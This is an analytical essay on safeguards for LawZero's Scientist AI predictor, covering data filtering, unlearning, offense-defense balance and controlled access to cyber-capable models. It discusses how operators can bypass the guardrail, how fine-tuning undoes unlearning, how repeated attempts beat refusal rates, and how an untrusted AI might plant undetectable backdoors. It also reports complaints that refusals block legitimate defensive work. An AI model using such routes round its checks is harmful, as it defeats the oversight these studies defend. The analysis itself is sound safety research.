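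*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always tell them apart. For policies with no such algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The result applies to models that can produce text of any length, so it matters more for the Explainer's written reasons than for the Predictor's numbers. The proof doesn't establish how often mistakes would happen, and a guardrail could make very few on the questions people actually ask.

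A fair comparison of guardrails holds the number of false refusals constant, because any guardrail can catch more attackers by refusing more people. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this for monitors that look for signs of harm inside a language model. At the same rate of false alarms, one type of monitor caught 22% to 24% of cases, about 10 percentage points fewer than the model's own refusals did. The paper didn't test the Scientist AI guardrail, which estimates consequences instead of reading a model's internal activity. But the Predictor has no refusals of its own, so they would all have to come from its guardrail. LawZero could run the same kind of comparison on its first products, counting both the attackers they stop and the honest researchers they turn away.

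### Users and operators

These safeguards restrain only users. An operator can get around the guardrail without deleting it by raising the threshold α until nothing triggers it, removing a harm from the list, or no longer supplying earlier queries. The copyable-context theorem also doesn't cover anyone who holds a model's weights.

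## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing the guardrail helps an operator much less if developers have kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model. For example, a predictor that never learned how safes open can't explain how to open one, even to someone who has stolen its weights.

Developers can filter documents about the hazard out of the training data. They can also train on everything and then try to remove the topic from the finished network, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can build a narrow predictor for a single field, such as weather, that doesn't need to learn about the hazard.

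Filtering fits the Scientist AI design better than unlearning does. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact Bayesian posterior for the training data fully satisfies. A Predictor trained on fewer documents can still give honest answers based on less evidence. But if the full data support a 90% chance that chilling the lock on a certain safe will open it, unlearning would have to push the Predictor's answer away from 90%, contradicting its own evidence.

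### Filtering a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without documents on worrying areas of biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Another language model compiled the filter's list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. A program then flagged every document containing at least two of the terms. Dropping all the flagged documents removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder filter, which kept any flagged document that a small classifier rated harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training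 did.

They tested the models on harmless public biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and everyday reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

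The filtered models still lacked most of the filtered knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as safeguards added after the original training. One of those safeguards, an unlearning method called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did as long as nobody altered the model, but even harmless further training soon undid it. A company could therefore remove the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

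These models were small and much weaker than the best of their time. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, although they expect anyone trying to restore the knowledge would struggle to find good data. None of their safeguards, alone or combined, withstood every kind of attack they tried.

Filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents loses good data, while token-level filters remove only the passages. According to *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering gives a better balance between what a model keeps and what it loses, and the effect strengthens with model size. Scientist AI could probably filter this finely too, because contextualization already turns documents into separate statements.

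### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that predicts DNA sequences. It learned from 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). Its developers deliberately left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Filtering genetic data this way is simpler than filtering text because genetic databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

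Later studies, including *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) on Evo 2 and *DETER* on language models, treat an excluded ability as one that a model can regain with enough further training. On this view, exclusion only increases the amount of training needed.

Exclusion also covers only the categories developers choose. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on Evo 2's internal activity. Given one stretch of DNA linked to antimicrobial resistance and one without that link, their best classifier ranked the two correctly 97.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For bacterial virulence, the figure was 83.3%. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses but not bacteria, so their filter hadn't failed. Guntoro and colleagues did this work at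 a hackathon as a step towards screening DNA samples for threats, and their classifiers would have had little to detect if Evo 2 had learned nothing about resistance.

### Working out what was left out

A filter removes the documents that state a fact, but a model may be able to infer the fact from the documents that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training language models on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. A model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training document had named it. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a fourth.

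In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about made-up chatbots and then inferred which of them had produced certain example answers. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Connecting the Dots* also found smaller models unreliable at similar inferences, which suggests that filtering may become easier to get around as models improve. Both experiments used simple puzzles, and reconstructing a body of technical knowledge would be much harder.

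Scientist AI should be better than a language model at inferring facts left out of its training data, because its training rewards it for finding hidden causes. When a document makes a claim, the Explainer must propose the underlying fact as a possible cause, and the Predictor must estimate how likely it is to be true. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to dominate the Predictor's explanations, because one fact can account for many documents.

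Suppose developers remove every manual that says cold weakens the lock on a certain safe, but keep news reports of burglaries. The Predictor starts with a 1% probability that cold weakens the lock. It then learns of ten independent burglaries of such safes, each on a freezing night. Each report is twice as likely if cold weakens the lock as if it doesn't, so the odds double ten times, from 1:99 to about 10:1. The probability rises to 91%, even if no report links the cold to the burglary.

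Bengio and colleagues also argued in 2025 that a system that learns theories should need much less data than one that learns answers directly. In their example, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, and a program that knew them became better than any human by training on games it generated itself. Removing every record of an opening from its data would not have stopped it from discovering that opening. Scientist AI would similarly train on examples generated from its own theories, including situations that are rare in the real data.

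There are limits to what a Predictor can work out from theory alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that the equations of physics are short, but using them to make exact predictions about molecules is intractable, and approximate predictions can require simulations that take a lot of computation. Many biological details are also accidents of evolution that no short theory would predict. Without measurements, a calibrated Predictor should therefore often remain unsure about what its developers left out, which would make its answers less useful to an attacker.

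### When the guardrail doesn't know the hazard

The same missing knowledge can make the guardrail worse, because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimate of how much harm an answer would cause. Suppose developers leave everything about safes out of the training data, and a user asks which household cleaner weakens a certain alloy. Old safes are made of this alloy, so a Predictor trained on all the data estimates that answering would raise the chance of a burglary from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is a rise of 1.6 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would refuse. The filtered Predictor estimates no rise, so the guardrail would allow the answer even if the user were a thief who had learned from an old catalogue what the safe is made of.

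General caution about unfamiliar topics wouldn't fix this, because the guardrail reacts only to a rise in estimated risk. A Predictor without information about the connection might give burglary a 10% chance whether or not the scaffold releases the answer, so the rise would be zero.

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues requires the dataset to reveal more about the world's causal structure as it grows, and training to give real weight to questions about the designated harm. Filtering out dangerous knowledge makes both requirements harder to meet on the topics where the guardrail most needs to be right.

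The most promising reply is to use two models, a filtered Predictor that answers users and an unfiltered one that only checks the answers before release. The unfiltered model would be at least as capable as the one it guards, as Bengio and colleagues require. Users would learn from it only whether it had approved an answer, which reveals far less than questioning it directly. But this dangerous model would still exist, and its custodian would have to protect it from theft and from misuse by its operators.

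Another option is to keep the dangerous documents in a database with restricted access. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer biology questions when given the relevant text. This is a weakness if a user can supply the text or the scaffold can find it on the web, though someone who can find a document can often read it without help. But if the developer controls the database, it could give access only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The scaffold could also attach documents from the database when the guardrail estimates harm, so that the Predictor would know about safes only while checking an answer.

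Nobody appears to have tried this, and the experiment is weak evidence that it would work. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the text, and recognizing that a question about household cleaners might help a burglar is harder than finding an answer in a passage.

Developers could also keep general warnings and remove the details. A guardrail may need only a warning that safes of a certain make are vulnerable. This would work better for hiding a safe's combination than for hiding a weakness that the Predictor could work out from the warning.

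### Narrow and distilled predictors

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described two ways to restrict an AI agent to a narrow field, which would also apply to predictors. Developers can train it on a limited dataset for one task, or distill it from a general system by training a smaller model on the larger one's answers to many questions. A custodian could restrict access to a general predictor and publish small ones for crop diseases or the weather.

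O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues (2025) distilled models on filtered data and found that the unwanted abilities stayed suppressed. These models had at most 500 million weights, about a fourteenth as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Distillation could pass some of the general predictor's dangerous knowledge to the small one. Suppose the small predictor is meant to help museums plan their maintenance, and it is trained on the general predictor's ranking of which safes to replace first. If the safes that fail in the cold are at the top, the small predictor might infer why. Its developers would have to check what it could learn from the training answers, as well as which topics they cover.

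A narrow predictor would also assess harm outside its field poorly. One trained only on chemistry can't estimate what burglars would do with an answer, so it would still need a guard with broader knowledge. And a user with access to several narrow predictors could combine their answers.

### What medicine and defense would lose

O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering did no general damage doesn't cover the people it would affect most. They tested high-school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped heavily with the test of dangerous knowledge. That test includes questions about the modified viruses that doctors use to carry genes into cells in gene therapy. A model that can only guess at such questions would be of little use to a gene therapist.

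Evo 2's exclusion has a similar drawback. Researchers who design vaccines against human viruses or protect crops from plant viruses probably get less help from the model than those who study bacteria. Screening tools like Guntoro and colleagues' would presumably also work less well on the excluded viruses.

Access to a locked library would give approved researchers some of the knowledge left out of the model. It probably wouldn't replace what a predictor learns by comparing thousands of viruses during training, which is where a system built to find causes should be most valuable. A useful experiment would give vaccine researchers the same harmless tasks with a filtered and an unfiltered model, and measure how much longer they take with the filtered one.

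### Which hazards developers could leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviors.

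It also matters whether a scientific predictor could infer the omitted knowledge. It could not derive a safe's combination from theory, because the number is arbitrary, but it could work out from general knowledge of materials that cold makes some metals brittle. Developers can therefore exclude what Bostrom calls data hazards more easily than idea hazards.

The table applies this to several hazards. Its ratings are judgments, since the experiments on excluding scientific knowledge have mostly concerned biology.

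| Hazard | Where the knowledge is | Could a predictor work it out? | Prospects for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe combinations, private records | A few documents | Hardly ever | Good |
| Genomes of particular viruses | Labeled databases | With great difficulty | Fairly good, at a cost to medicine |
| Toxicity of chemicals | Drug-safety data | Often, from similar chemicals | Poor, because drug makers need the same data |
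| Weaknesses in software | Most writing about programming | Yes, if it can read the code | Poor |
| Persuasion | Nearly everything people write | Yes | Very poor |

Before training starts, developers also have to decide what to leave out. If chemists discovered next year that a common cleaner ruins safes, LawZero could add that harm to the guardrail's list the same day, but removing the knowledge from the Predictor would mean retraining it or relying on unlearning. Exclusion is therefore most valuable for models that a developer plans to release openly, because copies may run without a guardrail and can't be recalled.

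## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same predictor

An openly released predictor reaches both attackers and defenders. A thief might ask it which safes fail in the cold, but the owners of those safes could ask the same question and replace any that do. The offense-defense balance describes which side gains more when everyone has the same capability.

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, including how much damage attacks do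 and how difficult they are. It suggests that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it further towards defense either way. But a custodian deciding whether to release a predictor still has to work out which way the release would push the balance.

### Why the balance can reverse

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a ratio such as 3 to 1 can change as both sides invest more, even if they always invest equally. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border does little because the attacker can go around it, but a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. Germany used such a gap in 1940, since France had not extended its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

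In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who finds gaps, and later helps the defender, who eventually covers them all. They found this pattern for both ground invasions and undiscovered software flaws. In the software model, both sides search the same program, and the attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as extra investment, so the model can also describe a predictor that estimates where the flaws are.

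Suppose a program has 20 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of one another, and the defender repairs whatever it finds at once. The attacker then has a usable flaw whenever he finds one that the defender missed, which happens with probability p(1 − p) for each flaw. His chance of having at least one is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
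|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | over 99% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When attackers and defenders both search badly for flaws in a program, the attacker finds almost none. When both search very well, the attacker finds nearly all of them, but the defender has already repaired them. A predictor that raised the share of flaws each side finds from 1% to 10% would do a lot of harm, while one that raised it from 90% to 99% would do a lot of good. Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws, so it is hard to tell which case applies to a real program.

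The reversal also requires that the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, 2 out of 10 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

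### Slow repairs, unequal access and shared answers

The last row of the table assumes that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. If it repaired only nine in ten before the attacker could use them, the attacker's chance at 99% would be about 90%, not 18%. If it repaired fewer than half in time, every improvement in search would help the attacker.

One side might also use the predictor more than the other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organizations that lag behind in cybersecurity, points out that defenders' eventual advantage depends on whether they invest. If attackers found half the flaws in a small hospital's software while the hospital still found 1%, the attackers would almost certainly have a flaw they could use. If the hospital found 99%, the attackers' chance of having one would be about 10%.

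Two people who use the same predictor may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If their searches always gave the same result for four flaws in five, the attacker's chance in the 50% row would fall from over 99% to 64%. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that highly optimized tools might agree more than human experts do. They call the short-term effect of automated search ambiguous because more searching helps attackers at first, while more agreement helps defenders. Scientist AI should produce a lot of agreement, since identical queries get the same result, but the defender would have to think of the same queries as the attacker.

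The attacker's chances also depend on how many flaws he needs. Stuxnet, an attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. In the 90% row, the attacker has an 85% chance of finding at least one usable flaw but only about a 10% chance of finding at least four. An attacker who doesn't mind whom he hits has an easier task. At 99%, his chance against one program is 18%, but if he searches ten programs with 20 flaws each, his chance of finding at least one usable flaw is about 86%.

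### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. Their analysis applies well to a public predictor, which would in effect publish its answers for anyone who asked.

They judge an attacker's gain by whether he would have got the knowledge anyway and whether he could use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. A good scientific predictor would probably widen this zone in both directions. It might find things only a few of the world's best scientists could have found, so even strong teams would gain. Users could also keep asking for more detailed explanations, so some weaker teams would gain too.

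Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether a good defense exists, how many people would work on it, and how much it would cost to spread. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send out the repair over the internet. But when a researcher published a weakness in 2003 in the master-key systems that many apartment buildings and hotels use, the only complete remedy was to replace the system by hand in each building. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders. For example, a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

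Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by arguing that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This would also be a good rule for predictors, since each release in a series can look harmless compared with the one before it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tentatively conclude that publication would help attackers more than defenders for a significant fraction of misusable AI research, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion covers only security and leaves out benefits such as new medicines, which are the main reason to build a scientific predictor.

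### Software

Defenders have the best prospects in software, where repairs are easy to copy and a program has a limited number of flaws. Developers can also search a program before anyone else sees it, an advantage the 20-flaw model leaves out. If they used a predictor that found 90% of the flaws, about 2 of the 20 would remain at release. Attackers with the same predictor would find those 2 only if they asked better questions or used more computation.

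The GTG-1002 campaign and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, both described earlier, show that AI agents can get into real organizations' systems, but not how quickly defenders with similar models could have found and closed the gaps beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may also help malicious people find and exploit them, and treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

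Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run if their tools found large majorities of the flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI that writes code might make this harder by adding flaws faster, or easier by checking the code as it writes. Organizations running old software that nobody maintains would gain little either way.

### Biology

The same report cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and says that AI may tilt the balance further. One reason is that defenses take time. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and doubles every week. Doctors notice it after 4 weeks, and a vaccine reaches people 16 weeks later. By then cases have doubled 20 times, to about 10 million.

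If vaccine design took 2 of the 16 weeks and a predictor made it instant, there would be about 2.6 million cases. Detecting the outbreak 2 weeks earlier would have the same effect. Halving the whole 16 weeks would cut the total to about 41,000, but a predictor can't do much to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery. Real outbreaks also slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so assuming steady doubling overstates the later case counts.

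*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of work.

Attackers, like defenders, depend on slow physical work, and vaccine researchers have far more laboratories, money and staff than almost any attacker and can work openly. A predictor gives the larger speedup to whichever project spends more of its time on decisions and less on physical work, but nobody has measured this for both sides. Defenders also have to prepare for many possible agents, while an attacker chooses one. Defenses that work against many diseases at once, such as better ventilation, would come closest to protecting against all of them.

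Defenders can also act before an outbreak starts. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous proteins or organisms. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this software would recognize proteins that AI had redesigned. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software did not consistently catch them.

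The team included Microsoft researchers and worked with four DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on team member Eric Horvitz's website. They wrote and deployed updates for the screening software. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the actual proteins would have behaved.

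This is the best example so far of defenders using AI design tools to find a weakness and repair it. The repair was fairly easy to spread because it went into software that companies already used, which is the favorable case in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis. It protects only orders placed with companies that install it, and it covers variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert says that a significant challenge will be to predict which future synthetic proteins would be a concern. A scientific predictor could help a screening company do that, but those are also the predictions an attacker would most want.

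### Persuasion

In persuasion, it isn't clear who the defender would be. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social behavior. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive over the phone using artificial speech. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched.

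The reader of a message is one possible defender. Warning people about false messages may help, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warnings can be burdensome and can make people distrust true information. A reader who checked each claim with an honest predictor could still be misled by a one-sided selection of true claims.

A telephone company or social media platform could try to detect AI-generated messages. Detecting the faked voice might mean monitoring private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also learn from a detector. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly to help people defend against it. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples.

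The defender might instead be a rival campaign. Suppose two campaigns, one for a new bypass and one against it, use the same predictor to choose their letters, and each persuades 4% of all voters to switch to its side. The result of the vote doesn't change, so neither campaign gains an advantage. But 8% of voters, whom nobody was defending, have changed their minds because of the letters the predictor ranked highest.

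Persuasion therefore resembles the missile case more than the software case. A defender would have to protect every reader from every new message, and protecting someone from one message does little to protect them from the next.

### Whether trustworthy predictors strengthen defense

Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that LawZero's research would help reduce several known dangers of AI, including intentional misuse. The best argument for this may be that defenders need to trust their tools more than attackers do. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues worry that an untrusted AI asked to help design future systems might suggest code with back doors that people can't detect. A hospital that uses AI to repair its software faces the same risk, and it might learn that a repair was bad only after a break-in, whereas an attacker often finds out whether a method works by trying it.

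An honest predictor could estimate how likely each proposed repair is to contain a back door, and the hospital could spend its time on the doubtful ones. Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI to generate stress tests for other AI systems and to flag dangerous cases before release. Attackers would gain less from honest estimates when failed attempts do them little harm, as in much hacking. When testing is expensive or might expose them, calibrated answers would help them too. Bengio's claim is therefore more convincing for software than for biology.

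A predictor would give defenders limited help against hostile AI, because a hostile operator would not use it as a guardrail on his own agent. It could help only with general defenses such as repairing software, where speed would matter a lot. If a predictor found a flaw in seconds but an administrator took a week to approve the repair, an agent working without human approval would have a week to exploit the flaw. Bengio and colleagues think that defense might also require a safe superintelligent agent.

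### Giving defenders access first

If slow repair is the main problem, a custodian could let defenders use a predictor before everyone else. Computer security already works this way, since researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about fake text.

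In the 20-flaw model, a head start doesn't help the defender if it repairs flaws as soon as it finds them, because the attacker never gets ahead. It helps when repairs take time. Suppose both sides can find 99% of the flaws, but the defender has repaired only half of the flaws it found by the day of release. The attacker almost certainly has a usable flaw. If a head start had let the defender repair 99% of the flaws it found, the attacker's chance of having one would be about 33%.

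Two students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2 thought OpenAI's staged release of the model was pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several months. But the right delay depends on how long it takes to build defenses. A month might be enough to update most phones but not to develop a vaccine, and it is unclear how anyone would use extra time to defend against persuasion.

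A custodian could also keep defenders permanently ahead by giving them better models than the public has. If defenders found 99% of the flaws and attackers found 90%, the attackers' chance of finding a flaw that defenders missed would be about 17%, compared with 85% if both found 90%. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cautions that this lead may disappear when a field approaches its performance ceiling. If no tool could ever find more than 90% of the flaws, attackers would eventually catch up and their chance would return to 85%. Where offense has a strong advantage, a lead may not be enough to protect defenders even while it lasts.

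Giving defenders early access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Large software companies are easy to identify, but they are the defenders most able to find flaws without help. A small hospital would gain more but is less likely to be included. Some defenders are also attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that many people believe national governments stockpile flaws that others haven't discovered, for use in future attacks. An agency with early access to a predictor could report the flaws it found to the software makers or keep them secret.

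## Controlled access, weight security and release policy

Defenders keep a head start only as long as the custodian can prevent everyone else from running a copy of the predictor. Anyone who obtains the weights can run it on their own or rented computers, and the custodian then cannot control who uses it or what they ask.

### What a copy leaves behind

In the Scientist AI design, nearly every safeguard sits outside the weights. Bengio and colleagues write that avoiding unsafe actions is "handled exclusively by the Guardrail and Scaffold" once the system is in use. Someone who stole only the Predictor would not have the guardrail, the list of harms, the running total of risk or the query log. They would need their own scaffold, but a short program that sends a question and prints a number would be enough.

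Unlike an assistant, the Predictor has no trained refusals for a thief to remove, because under LawZero's design developers never train it to act or play a conversational role.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is the only safeguard that remains when someone copies the weights. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. If developers keep that knowledge in because medicine needs it, preventing misuse depends entirely on keeping the weights secure.

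### From closed models to open ones

A model's custodian has several options between keeping it private and publishing it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this middle ground its name. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled interface and never receive the weights.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the custodian can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Published findings | Decide every use |
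| Finished outputs | The result of a fixed task | Decide which tasks exist |
| Interface for approved users | Answers to their own questions | Check identity, limit and log queries, withdraw access |
| Public interface | The same, for anyone | Limit and log queries, block accounts |
| Weights on request | A copy under a license | Choose the recipients |
| Open weights | A copy for anyone | Almost nothing |
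| Fully open release | Also the training data and code | Almost nothing |

Shevlane separates controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what, through software such as answer filters or procedures such as vetting applicants. A developer who didn't want a model to diagnose patients could refuse access to anyone who wanted it for that purpose, instead of removing medical text from the training data. A predictor's custodian could handle virology the same way and avoid much of the loss to medicine that comes with filtering the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it without the use controls.

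Shevlane argues that withholding part of a model usually fails because any practical knowledge that allows good uses also allows bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that turned its output into text, since its replies were sometimes offensive. Some users found replacement code online, and the rest had a chatbot that couldn't produce text. Releasing a Predictor without its scaffold would be worse, because the Predictor would still work and only the safeguard would be missing.

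Developers can also try to restrict the use of a copy that runs on the user's own machine. They can encrypt the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, or build it so that it breaks when anybody alters it. Shevlane considers this harder than keeping the model on the developer's servers. Protection against alteration would also do little to prevent misuse of a predictor, because a malicious user has no reason to alter it. Safeguards would have to stop the user from running it.

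### The parts of a controlled interface

Controlled access usually starts with identity checks. In the example of the jammed safe, if owners were to get an average value of 0.7, thieves who copied their questions got at least 0.45. Suppose the custodian answers only people who pass a check, and that 90% of owners and 10% of thieves pass. Those who pass must get slightly fuller answers to keep the owners' average at 0.7, but the thieves' average falls to about 0.05. If 55% of thieves passed, it would fall only to about 0.30. A check therefore helps roughly in proportion to how hard it is for the wrong people to pass, and the tenth of owners who fail it lose all access.

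Access tiers let the custodian require stronger evidence of identity and purpose when the answers are more dangerous. A school might need only an email address to ask about weather, while a laboratory would have to name its institution and project to ask about viruses.

Custodians can also restrict the kinds of query they accept. OpenAI sorted uses of its GPT-3 models into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. Shevlane also describes how a developer could wrap a general model in a fixed template so that it answered only questions about mathematics. A museum service built this way might accept the make and age of a safe and return a date for replacing it. A thief could not ask it about cold weather or run the predict-and-choose loop through it, because he wouldn't control the query.

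Limits on query volume are less effective against small malicious projects. The tennis player's project took 30 ratings, as many as a doctor might need in a morning. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would slow a search through thousands of plans but still allow 33 projects of that size each day.

Query logs let the custodian notice when two accounts each request half of the same map, and check what an account did before it was blocked. But six months of a virologist's queries would amount to a list of her unpublished ideas, ranked by how promising she found them, and the custodian might work for a competitor or suffer a break-in. Shevlane says that developers can monitor in ways that preserve privacy, but the more they delete or separate the records, the harder it is to detect misuse spread across accounts.

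### Restricted access to hacking skills

The largest experiments with these controls concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos models are its most capable for security work and biology. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would share the first one with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could secure widely used software. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Everyone else can use Claude Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

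Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has sorted security professionals into three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and the tools for them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
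| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want the higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, and Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and election interference. Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, though some with existing exemptions can avoid this. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would keep the records on the customer's own servers and scan them there automatically, which would reduce the loss of privacy.

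Customers of approved security firms can benefit from a model without having access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a patch or an alert. This approach suits scientific predictors particularly well, because many people who would benefit from one need only a fixed kind of answer, such as whether a batch of vaccine has spoiled.

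OpenAI has taken a similar route with GPT-6 Astra. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level on its scale of cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It planned to give approved defenders access next through Daybreak Blue, a tier it had introduced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that these customers can use Astra for common defensive tasks.

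The public version still depends on refusals. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts. It accepts that these checks will sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security.

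Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models, which defenders had already complained about. The companies are trying to reduce these rates. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because the model now lets people look for flaws, though not write code to exploit them. A predictor would mostly be permitted under this rule, since it could estimate where a flaw was without writing any code.

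Vetting can also fail. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a September 2026 blog post, reports that outsiders reached a restricted Mythos model partly through a contractor's access. The account is secondhand, but it fits a general weakness of the approach, since each approved organization adds people the custodian has never met.

### Biology and the case of AlphaFold 3

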